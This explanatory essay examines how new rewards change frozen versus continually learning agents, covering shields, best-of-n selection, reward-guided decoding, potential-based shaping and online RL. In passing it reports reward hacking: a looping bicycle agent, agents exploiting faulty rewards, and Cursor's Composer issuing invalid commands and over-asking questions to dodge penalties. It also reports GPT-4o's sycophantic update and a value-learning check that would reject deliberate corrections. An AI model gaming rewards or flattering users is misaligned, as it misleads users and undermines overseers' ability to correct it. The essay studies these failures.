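The tip gives the model no reason to prefer either route. The score is useful if the model has the scores from other trips and has learned to compare them. The statement about the 5 points describes the reward function, so a model that can interpret it can work out the better route before making any trips. This case is closer to the earlier experiment with a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

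A direct instruction can fail even though the model doesn't need to reason about rewards to follow it. Kwon and colleagues told Qwen-3.5-9B to try something meaningfully different from the attempts in its memory. The model still reproduced one of those attempts in about 30% of its answers, almost the same rate as without the instruction.

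## Does screening or ranking a frozen policy's outputs change the policy?

If the network doesn't follow an instruction to stay off the flowers, the owner can put a program between the network and the wheels. In this setup, called output selection, the program passes on the action the network outputs, replaces it, or picks one of several.

Screening or ranking the outputs changes what the robot does but not what the network proposes. Suppose the frozen network proposes the short route on 90% of trips and the long route on 10%, and the program rejects every short route and asks again. The robot now always takes the long route, but the network still proposes the short one 90% of the time. If the owner removes the program, the robot goes back to crossing the flowers on 90% of its trips, because the rejections did not change the network's weights.

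A frozen policy's proposals stay the same only when its inputs do. If screening sometimes blocks a robot's moves, the robot may end up in places it seldom visited before. A log of its proposals would then look different, even though the policy had not changed.

### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield is a program that checks each action against a safety rule before the agent carries it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from the rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses the action and the environment chooses what happens next. Solving the game identifies every state from which the agent can follow the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

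The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres, so the shield keeps it shut when the tank holds more than 93 litres, before any overflow occurs.

Engineers can put a shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe actions. A shield after the agent also works on a fixed policy, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

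In the garden, the rule might be "never cross the flower bed". With this shield, the robot that uses the frozen table of action values stays off the flowers but never delivers the parcel. The shield lets it walk to the midpoint because it can still turn back from there. The shield then blocks the crossing, the robot returns to the junction, and the table sends it to the midpoint again. Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shields to interfere as little as possible, so the shield allows the robot to keep walking back and forth, since that doesn't break the rule.

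The owner could add a deadline, which a shield can enforce because a missed deadline, like a crossing, happens at a definite moment. If the robot must deliver within four steps without crossing the bed, the shield has to block the short route at the junction, because a robot at the midpoint would not have time to go back and take the paving. If the deadline is six steps, the robot makes one pointless trip to the midpoint before the shield forces it onto the paving.

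The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If the model omits a flower bed that is in the real garden, the shield will let the robot walk over it. In a slippery environment, there may be no completely safe action, so some shields work with probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that builds the model automatically for small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent has to avoid slipping into lava, and the tool considers how low the agent can keep its probability of ever slipping in. The user chooses a threshold, and the tool computes the shield once, before training.

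A shield also blocks an action regardless of the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the robot would still do better by crossing the flowers, but a rule against crossing would prevent it.

Even an agent that trains behind a shield may not learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks. Alshiekh and colleagues consider crediting a blocked action with the reward for its safe replacement, which gives the agent no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. They also consider punishing the blocked action, but this does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. They say the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

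### Choosing the best of several proposals

A program can also ask the network for several complete proposals and use the one with the highest score. Developers often do this with language models, under the name best-of-n sampling. Given an input x, the program draws n independent outputs from the frozen policy and selects

y = yₖ, where k = argmaxⱼ r(x, yⱼ)

Here r is any scoring rule, including a reward written after training. The delivery robot's program could score whole routes with the new reward, giving 3 to the short route and 6 to the long one. It would then take the long route whenever that route was among the samples. With four samples, the probability of this is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

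The general formula comes from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The probability of selecting output y is

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y | x) = F(y | x)ⁿ − F⁻(y | x)ⁿ

F is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The formula takes the probability that all n samples score no higher than y and subtracts the probability that they all score lower, which gives the probability that y is the best. If the network never proposes y, F and F⁻ are equal and the result is zero for every n, so drawing more samples will not make a robot take the long route if its network never proposes it.

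Beirami and colleagues call π⁽ⁿ⁾ a new policy, which is reasonable as a description of what the whole system does. They measure how far it moves from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln[π⁽ⁿ⁾(y | x) / π(y | x)] over the outputs that the system selects. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. They prove that

KL divergence ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The proof assumes that the samples are independent, that no two different outputs have the same reward, and that the number of possible outputs is finite. Many earlier papers had used the right-hand side as the exact divergence. It is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the samples, as with long texts. It can be far too high when there are only a few possible outputs, as in the garden:

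| Samples | Chance of the long route | Average return with the penalty | Actual divergence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 4.0 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 65% | 5.0 | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 50 | 99% | 6.0 | 2.26 | 2.93 |

The actual divergence cannot exceed ln 10 (about 2.30), which it would reach if the robot always took the long route, but the bound keeps growing with n.

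The bound does not depend on the size of the reward, and the selection rule uses only the order of the scores. With four samples, raising the penalty from 5 to 500 leaves the chance of the long route at 34%. To change the behaviour further, the owner has to draw more samples, and each additional one helps less. Beirami and colleagues show that the output selected from n samples can beat a single ordinary sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for four samples and 99% for 99.

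Drawing more samples also makes it more likely that one of them benefits from a mistake in the scoring rule. Suppose 2% of the network's proposals cut across a corner of the flower bed that the scoring program misclassifies as paving, so they score 8. At least one such proposal appears among four samples 8% of the time, and among 100 samples 87% of the time. The program will choose one whenever it appears. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) warns of the same problem in language models, where searching only for the text with the highest reward can produce unnatural text that the model would hardly ever write. The paper instead aims for a distribution that favors high reward but stays close to the original model.

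### Steering a text as the model writes it

Best-of-n sampling has to finish every text before it can compare them. In reward-guided generation, a program steps in at each token instead. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) gives a common version of the rule, which scores each possible next token by

score = ln π(next token | text so far) + β · V(text including that token)

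The first term comes from the frozen language model. V is a separate model's estimate of how good the text is, and β sets how much this estimate counts. The program then picks the token with the highest score or samples from a softmax of the scores.

We can apply the same rule to the robot's choice of route, with V equal to 3 for the short route and 6 for the long one. The long route's probability starts at 10% and rises to 33% when β is 0.5, 69% when β is 1, and 98% when β is 2. The size of the penalty does matter here. If it were 10 instead of 5, a β of 0.5 would raise the long route's probability to 86%. But if the network gave the long route a probability of zero, the logarithm of that probability would be minus infinity, and no finite reward could offset it.

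A user can adjust the reward during use without changing the language model. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) does this for models that describe images. One reward penalizes mentioning objects that are not in the picture, and the other favours mentioning more of the objects that are. The user sets the relative weight of the two rewards with a number between 0 and 1.

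V is the difficult part because reward models usually learn to score finished texts, but the program has to judge unfinished ones. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* cites earlier work showing that a reward model for full texts can give arbitrary scores to partial ones. The study of image descriptions found that a good description can get a low score simply because it stops in the middle of a word. A useful V has to predict how the text will turn out if the model continues from this point, which makes it closer to an action value than to a reward.

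Guidance also takes a lot of computation. Methods that work token by token have to run the reward model on every candidate for each token (*Sailing by the Stars*, 2025). Some researchers reduce this computation by scoring whole steps of reasoning. In *FastGuide* (2026), Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal worked on diffusion language models, which start with masked text and fill it in over several rounds. Their program calculates the reward's influence once per round and reuses it for several tokens. On three benchmarks, it ran up to 4.4 times as fast as guiding one token at a time and produced text of similar quality.

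### Why adding the penalty to old action values fails

A robot at the junction resembles a half-written text, since the value of its next step depends on what it does afterwards. The owner might overlook this and simply add the new penalty to the frozen table whenever the robot chooses an action:

a = argmaxₐ [ Q_old(s, a) + b(s, a) ]

Here b is −5 for crossing the flower bed and 0 for every other step. The rule sends the robot into the same loop as the shield and the planner that looked one step ahead using old stored values. Each round trip adds −2 to the return, so after 50 of them the robot has a return of −100. The rule therefore doesn't optimize the combined return, even though it uses both the old values and the new reward.

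The rule fails because an action value covers the whole rest of the trip, while b covers only one step. The short route's old value of 8 includes the benefit of crossing the flowers later, but nothing in the sum at the junction includes the cost. The new return is the old return plus all the penalties, so for any policy π the correct action value is

Q_new(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) + B(s, a)

where B is the expected total of present and future penalties if the robot takes action a and then follows π. For the robot's old policy, the two ways of adding the penalty compare as follows:

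| Place | Action | Old value | With the immediate penalty | With the long-run penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Short route | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Junction | Long route | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Midpoint | Cross | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Midpoint | Turn back | 7 | 7 | 2 |

With the long-run penalty, the robot takes the long route from the junction and delivers the parcel. An engineer could train a separate network to predict B from recorded trips, without changing the table. The recordings would need to include some trips on the long route for the network to learn that those trips incur no penalty.

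In the last row, turning back scores only 2 because the calculation assumes the robot would then cross the flowers anyway instead of taking the paving. Successor features for a single old policy have the same weakness.

Updating only B to reflect the better behaviour makes things worse, because the loop returns. Suppose B is now based on the robot turning back at the midpoint and then taking the paving. B then predicts no penalty for the short route, which scores 8 again because the old value is still based on a crossing. Both parts of the sum have to be based on the same later behaviour.

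### Changing what an agent learns or how it chooses

Knox and Stone compared ways of adding a second signal to a reinforcement learning agent. The signal came from people who watched the agent and pressed buttons to approve or disapprove of its actions. They used these ratings to build a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how a trainer would rate an action, and combined it with SARSA(λ), a learning algorithm related to Q-learning.

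Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight combinations on Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They carried four of them over to *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), which added the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The last column below follows from where each method uses Ĥ:

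| Method | How it uses Ĥ | What it would do to a frozen agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds β·Ĥ to the reward in each update | Nothing |
| Q augmentation | Adds β·Ĥ to the action values, both in updates and when choosing | Change its choices only |
| Action biasing | Adds β·Ĥ to the action values only when choosing | Change its choices |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β | Change its choices |

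On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing beat the learning algorithm alone and the trainer's model alone, in total reward and final performance. Reward shaping made no significant difference on the pole task, even at its best setting. Knox and Stone concluded that a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it interfered with the updates. In the 2010 tests, the agent did worse with Ĥ as an extra input than without it.

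Action biasing has the same form as the rule that sent the delivery robot into a loop, but the added number means something different. Knox and Stone explain that a trainer judges an action with its long-term effects in mind, so human feedback resembles an action value more than a reward. The owner's penalty arrives only when the robot crosses the bed, but a person who sees the robot set off for the midpoint can foresee the trampled flowers and disapprove at once. If this disapproval counted as −5 at the junction, the short route would score 3 and the robot would take the paving.

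These experiments don't show how well biasing would give a frozen agent a new goal, because the agents kept learning throughout and Knox and Stone used the feedback only to guide them towards the original task. They also made the feedback's influence fade. In the 2010 tests, β shrank by 2% after each episode, which gave the agent time to learn good values of its own. A frozen agent would learn nothing in the meantime, so if the trainer's −5 faded at this rate, the delivery robot would be back on the flowers after 46 trips.

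### Robots that choose among their own proposals

Recent work on robots combines frozen policies with learned estimates of long-run value. The policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a short series of movements. Many of them generate these movements by refining random noise, so the same input can produce different movements.

Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, had a frozen policy attempt each of four simulated tasks 100 times and recorded whether it succeeded. They then trained a small network, the verifier, to estimate

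Q(x, U) = probability of success after doing U in situation x and then following the frozen policy

For every decision, the policy proposes two series of movements, and the robot carries out the one with the higher estimated action value, where success earns a reward of 1.

In simulation, the verifier raised average success from 78.8% to 82.3%. Choosing at random between the two proposals gave 77.5%. A random choice has the same distribution as a single proposal, so the difference of 1.3 points between those two must be chance, and the verifier's gain of 3.5 points is not much larger. The results on a real robot arm are more convincing:

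| Task | Frozen policy alone | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Put a soft toy on a plate | 64% | 94% |
| Take a cube out of a drawer and close it | 38% | 52% |
| Put a strawberry in a closet and close the door | 32% | 56% |
| Average | 44.7% | 67.3% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials. The difference on the drawer task could be due to chance, but the overall difference is very unlikely to be. In some soft toy trials, the policy alone closed the gripper before reaching the toy, whereas with the verifier the robot kept approaching. The policy could already produce the better movement but did not do so reliably.

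Hsieh and colleagues also had two large general models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, choose between the two proposals, and neither achieved a higher success rate than the small verifier. GPT-6 Astra took about 7.4 seconds per decision, while the system with the verifier took 0.72 seconds. A robot that has to wait for every choice can't draw many samples. *RynnValue* (2026), which judges each proposal from a predicted video of its result, takes about 1.4 seconds to compare four proposals and 0.8 seconds to compare two.

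The information needed to rank proposals may already be inside the policy. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) reads a signal related to success from a frozen policy's internal activity and uses it to rank the policy's own proposals. On hard tasks, this ranking changed which movements the robot made. So a network can represent how well things are going without fully using that information when it acts.

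Selection can only pick from what the policy proposes. *RoVer* (2025) partly gets around this limit by adding random variations of the policy's proposal and moving them in a direction that a reward model predicts will be better. *Guided Action Flow* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the proposal while the policy is still producing it. It trains a critic, a network that estimates action values, on 40 recorded attempts per task. At each of the ten steps that turn noise into movements, it calculates which small change would raise the critic's estimate most and adjusts the movements in that direction.

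On six tasks with a real robot, the critic's guidance raised success from 60.0% to 82.5% while the policy's weights stayed fixed. To check that the critic's direction mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced it with a random one on three of the tasks. Success fell 13.3 points below that of the policy alone, while the critic's direction raised it by 25 points. A critic without the camera images also made the robot perform worse than it did with no critic, even though the policy still received the images.

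The nudged movements don't have to match anything the policy would have proposed, so this method is not limited to a fixed set of samples. However, the corrections were only about 3% to 5% as large as the typical difference between two of the policy's own proposals. Changes of that size can improve a grip, but they would not turn a plan to cross the flower bed into a plan to go around it on the paving.

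Hsieh and colleagues trained their scoring network on success at the original task, as did Yang and colleagues. A verifier trained that way for the delivery robot would count a trip across the flowers as a success, and the owner's penalty would not affect its choices. The owner could relabel the recorded trips with the new reward and retrain the verifier without changing the policy, provided some of those trips took the long route. But to make the policy itself propose the long route more often, the developers would have to train it on the selected trips, which would change its weights.

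## What changes if the deployed agent keeps learning?

The developers could also leave the learning rule running on the robot, so it trains on its own deliveries. The robot would then make online updates, which are changes to its weights or stored values based on experience from deployment. The owner's penalty would count toward R in the learning rule as well as being recorded in the log, so it could change the numbers the robot compares at the junction.

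### Two crossings, then the paving

Suppose the developers switch Q-learning back on with a step size of one half, so each update moves an entry halfway to its new estimate. To keep the example short, the long route is now a single action worth 6. The robot is greedy, so it always takes the action with the highest value, and it breaks ties in favour of crossing the flowers. With the penalty, a crossing earns 4.

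| Update | Delivery | Action | New estimate | Entry for that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Short route, to the midpoint | −1 + 9 = 8 | 8 → 8 |
| 2 | 1 | Cross | 4 | 9 → 6.5 |
| 3 | 2 | Short route, to the midpoint | −1 + 7 = 6 | 8 → 7 |
| 4 | 2 | Turn back | −1 + 7 = 6 | 7 → 6.5 |
| 5 | 2 | Short route, to the midpoint | −1 + 6.5 = 5.5 | 7 → 6.25 |
| 6 | 2 | Cross | 4 | 6.5 → 5.25 |
| 7 | 3 | Short route, to the midpoint | −1 + 6.5 = 5.5 | 6.25 → 5.875 |
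| 8 | 3 | Turn back | −1 + 6 = 5 | 6.5 → 5.75 |
| 9 | 3 | Long route | 6 | 6 → 6 |

At the seventh update, the value of the short route drops below 6. The robot is already on its way to the midpoint, so it turns back, takes the paving, and keeps using it on every later delivery.

The learning robot earns 3, 1, 4 and 6 on its first four deliveries. A frozen robot would earn 3 each time, so the learner is one point behind after three deliveries and two points ahead after four. At the end, the learner's table still lists the short route at 5.875, although it is worth 4 under the new reward, because the robot no longer goes that way. The robot still picks the better route, since a greedy robot chooses whichever route has the higher entry and the two entries are in the correct order.

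The size of the penalty matters for a robot that keeps learning, unlike for the frozen one. With a penalty of 1, the short route's value would settle at 7 and the robot would keep crossing, which is the best policy for that reward. With a penalty of 500, the robot would cross once. On its second delivery it would walk to the midpoint and back three times, until the short route's value fell below 6, and then take the paving.

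### What a greedy learner never tries

This robot found the long route without deliberately exploring, because its old values were too high. Each trip that earned less reward than predicted lowered them until the long route had the higher value. The same process can fail to find a better route if the table undervalues it.

Suppose the long route's entry had been 2 instead of 6, perhaps because something blocked the paving during training. Crossing earns 4, so its entry falls towards 4 but never below it, and the short route's entry therefore never goes below −1 + 4 = 3. That is more than 2, so the robot settles on the short route and earns 3 per delivery, although the paving would earn 6. The learning rule is running correctly throughout, but it never corrects the 2 because it updates an entry only when the robot takes that action.

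A greedy learner can miss an added bonus for the same reason. If the owner added 3 points for using the paving instead of subtracting 5 for the flowers, the long route would be worth 9. A robot with the original table would keep taking the short route for 8 points and never receive the bonus.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that doesn't look best. If the robot picks at random on one visit in ten, it tries the paving on about one visit in twenty. One such trip raises the paving's entry from 2 to 2 + ½ × (6 − 2) = 4, enough to beat a short route that has settled near 3. But the robot will keep exploring after it has learned to use the paving, so it will sometimes head towards the flowers again. An owner who cares a lot about the flowers might reduce exploration later, but the robot would then respond more slowly to the next change in reward.

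### Delay and credit assignment

In the table of updates, the first penalized crossing doesn't change the values at the junction. The robot has already updated the short route's entry by the time it crosses, so the penalty affects only the midpoint's value until the next delivery. The value of the delivery spread back just as slowly during training.

REINFORCE avoids this delay by using the return from each action to the end of the episode. The first choice then gets the full −5 in its first update. But REINFORCE updates every action using all the rewards that followed, including those the action did not cause. Working out which actions contributed to a reward is called the credit assignment problem.

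The problem gets harder when one score covers more behaviour. Suppose the owner sends only a total at the end of each day. Seven trips across the flowers at 3 each and three along the paving at 6 each would give 7 × 3 + 3 × 6 = 39. If the learning program divided this equally, each trip would get 3.9 regardless of its route. The program would have to compare days with different mixtures of routes to work out which was better.

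### Adding reward without changing the best policy

Designers sometimes add a reward only to make learning faster. For example, they might reward the robot for progress towards the door so that it doesn't have to wait for the delivery bonus. In one early experiment, however, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop to collect it repeatedly. The delivery robot could do the same if the owner gave it 3 points for each retreat from the flower bed. Each trip to the midpoint and back would earn −2 + 3 = +1, so the robot could earn more by repeating the trip forever than by delivering the parcel.

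Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential of the final state is set to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This adds the same amount to every policy's return from s₀, so the best policy is still the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps in a loop can still earn positive extra rewards. The cancellation guarantees only that looping cannot raise the total extra reward.

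In the garden, this kind of shaping can bring the flower-bed penalty forward. Suppose the midpoint has a potential of −5 and every other place has a potential of 0:

| Action | Reward with the penalty | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, to the midpoint | −1 | −5 | −6 |
| Cross | 4 | +5 | 9 |
| Turn back | −1 | +5 | 4 |
| Long route | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The full short route still earns 3 and the long route 6. But the first update at the junction now uses −6 + 9 = 3, which lowers the short route's entry from 8 to 5.5. The robot crosses the flowers on the first delivery and takes the paving from the second on, whereas without shaping it crossed the flowers twice.

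The owner could get the same result by editing the table. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) proves that a Q-learner with shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped one that has the potentials added to its initial entries, provided that both have the same experiences and choose actions by the differences between entries. Subtracting 5 from both entries at the midpoint gives 4 and 2. The first update at the junction is then −1 + 4 = 3, as before. The *Unified Framework* paper warns against assuming that this equivalence holds for every learning rule or for neural networks.

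Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment or only rescales the rewards. Even adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy when episodes end. An extra 2 points per step would make the short route worth 12 and the long route 14, while each walk to the midpoint and back would earn +2. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a constant shift is equivalent to a constant potential, which violates the requirement that final states have zero potential.

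The flower-bed penalty can change the best route because it is not potential-based: the robot never gets the 5 points back. A potential-based shaping reward could help the robot learn to avoid the flowers sooner, but it could not change which route is best.

### Learning in context, in weights, or in both

A deployed language model can learn by updating its weights, as the robot does here, or by keeping past attempts in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 109 tasks from four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. Within each environment, lessons from one task could help with the next.

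The model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through the tasks one at a time. It made 16 attempts at each task before learning from it, and only those attempts counted towards its score. It then learned from them, made a second set of attempts, and learned from those too before moving to the next task. The researchers repeated the experiment with five task orders.

For learning in the weights, they used two methods. GRPO is a relative of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's reward. SDPO trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or feedback from the environment. Both methods adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones alone. The table shows average success, using the best of four rules for keeping attempts in each row:

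| Weights | No past attempts in the prompt | Past attempts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Updated by GRPO | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| Updated by SDPO | 27.1% | 49.0% |

Keeping past attempts helped far more than updating the weights. GRPO added 8.2 points on its own, but only 2.2 points on top of the best rule for keeping attempts. The 2.2-point gain is uncertain, since GRPO added 0.4 to 6.7 points in four of the five task orders and slightly hurt the result in the fifth. The evidence is stronger for one of the other rules, where GRPO added 6.3 points and improved the result in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. SDPO had no consistent benefit, so updating the weights after deployment does not guarantee improvement.

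The frozen model's gain also depended on reward, because a program used reward to choose which attempts to keep. Two of the selection rules kept the attempt with the highest reward from each set of 16, even if it had failed. The other two, including the best one, kept only attempts that the grader had passed, and at most one per task. The saved attempts also included feedback on their outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model used that feedback or just copied good examples, which is the question Song's and Kwon's groups disagreed on.

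Keeping only successes worked better for the apps and the database. In the code repository, the frozen model solved 13.4% of tasks. Keeping the best attempt there, whether or not it succeeded, worked slightly better, probably because successes were too rare to fill the prompt with useful examples.

Even if training continues, GRPO can learn from a reward only if the reward differs between attempts. Suppose the delivery robot makes 16 trips and crosses the flowers every time. Each trip earns 3, the average is 3, and subtracting it leaves zero for every trip, so the robot learns nothing. A penalty of 500 for crossing the flowers would also leave zeros, because every trip would incur it. If one of the 16 trips used the paving and earned 6, the average would be about 3.19. That trip would count as +2.81 and each of the others as −0.19, so training would favour the paving.

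In an appendix, Mirtaheri and colleagues separate this variation in reward from the arrival of a new example in the prompt. A set of attempts can provide either without the other. Once the prompt is full, a rule that never discards old attempts can't add new ones, but differences in reward can still update the weights. In the code repository, the prompt filled up within the first five tasks under one such rule. On the remaining tasks, the model solved 43.5% with GRPO and 39.2% with frozen weights. Some of this difference could come from updates made before the prompt was full.

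With past attempts in its prompt, the model increasingly submitted database fixes without first running a test query. Adding GRPO brought the test queries back, and the model still avoided looking up facts about the environment that were already in its prompt. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test whether the extra test queries caused the higher success rate.

In a later test of a finished agent in the code repository, removing only the saved attempts lowered the success rate from 43.8% to 32.1%, and removing only the weight updates lowered it to 23.6%. The test used tasks the agent had already seen, in a single order, so the figures may partly reflect memorized answers.

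### When the new reward is a mistake

An agent that learns from new rewards will also learn from faulty ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested this on four small grid worlds and three simulated bodies. In each task, the agent could collect a reward that its designers did not intend. For example, a robot arm meant to reach a target could earn a bonus of 50 by holding still in a small region for 15 steps.

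They gave several agents the same early training and then put them in the environment with the faulty reward:

- **Frozen:** the agent stopped learning.
- **Ordinary learner:** the agent kept learning from the rewards it received, including the faulty ones.
- **Oracle:** the agent kept learning from the intended reward, which the other agents never saw.
- **Modification-considering value learning (MCVL):** the agent kept learning, but a check decided which experiences it could learn from.

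The ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards. The arm first received its bonus by chance, when a target happened to lie in the right region, and then learned to seek it. The frozen agents could not learn to do this, but on the three simulated bodies they fell well short of the oracle on the intended task. Their early training there used only random movements, so the shortfall shows the harm of stopping too soon and is weak evidence about freezing a well-trained agent.

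When a reward differs enough from what the agent predicted, MCVL trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then estimates how well each copy would do by the agent's current values, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it gets the lower estimate. MCVL performed about as well as the oracle on all seven tasks, but on the simulated bodies these checks made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

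The same check would stop the delivery robot from learning the owner's penalty. A copy that learned from the penalized crossing would take the long route and score 6 under the old values, while the other copy would take the short route and score 8, so the program would discard the crossing instead of learning from it. A check that evaluates new rewards by old values cannot distinguish a faulty reward from a deliberate correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that a badly calibrated initial estimate can entrench bad preferences.

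They also tested an agent that kept learning but took its rewards from a frozen model of the old reward function. It matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks, but its true performance collapsed on one of the other two. If this design worked in the garden robot, it would be a problem for the owner, because the robot's weights would change every day but no update would include the new penalty.

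### Replacing one frozen model with another

Many deployed systems learn from their users without updating the copy the users are talking to. The developer collects data from one frozen model, trains a new version on it, and replaces the old one.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and that for this one it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

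OpenAI believes the changes in the update together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept this behaviour in check. The new reward did not have to be large to do that. In the garden, a penalty just above 2 reverses the order of the two routes. But the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with the same update without the user ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

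OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained on ratings is likely to do well in a test that uses them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback in the update. Users rate an answer soon after reading it, before they find out whether the advice was good.

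OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions supplied to the model before each conversation, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A thumbs-down rating that weekend did not change the weights of the model that gave the answer. It could affect only a later version, if OpenAI used it in training.

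A model that is replaced periodically is frozen between replacements, so the proof about frozen policies still applies to it, whereas the delivery robot changed its route in the middle of a trip. Periodic replacement gives developers time to test each version and lets them return to an old one, but a fault in the reward can stay in use until the next replacement.

### Retraining every few hours

The gap between replacements can be short. Cursor, a code editor company, retrains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains that the company could have trained a separate program to hide suggestions that users would probably reject. That would have been output selection, but Cursor instead chose to change the model so that it would stop producing those suggestions.

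Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. The best policy is therefore to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%.

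The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. This is consistent with the model having mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

Cursor's learning rule, like REINFORCE, requires actions sampled from the policy it is updating. After an update, the existing data come from the previous policy, so Cursor releases the new version to users and collects fresh data. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

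Learning can go wrong without fresh data. Suppose the garden robot stays frozen for a week while the developers record its trips, all of them across the flowers. They then run Q-learning on the recordings until the values stop changing. The value of crossing falls to 4, but the robot never turned back in the recordings, so the value of turning back stays at 7. The value of the short route therefore falls only to −1 + 7 = 6. This ties with the long route, and the robot breaks the tie in favour of the flowers. The developers install the new table of values and freeze it. The robot then walks to the midpoint, turns back because 7 is higher than 4, and repeats this without ever delivering the parcel.

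A robot with online updates would soon lower its estimate of 7 for turning back, because it would turn back and learn from what happened next. Here, the estimate isn't corrected until the developers replace the policy again. Once they have recordings of the new behaviour, Q-learning lowers the value of turning back to 5 and the value of the short route to 4, so the next version takes the paved route.

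By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' reactions into rewards, updating the weights, testing the result and releasing it, as often as every five hours. In tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor reported these figures itself, without error margins, and has since released newer versions of the model.

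Jackson and colleagues also report two faults in the reward that Composer exploited during training. One was that their program initially discarded any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by issuing an invalid command when it was likely to fail, and it learned to do this on difficult tasks. The team fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

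The other fault was that Composer could avoid losing points by asking for clarification instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits. Composer began asking more questions and editing less. The team's monitoring showed the edit rate falling, so the team changed the reward function, and versions it trained afterwards stopped drifting away from editing.

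## How can one tell which mechanism changed an agent's behaviour?

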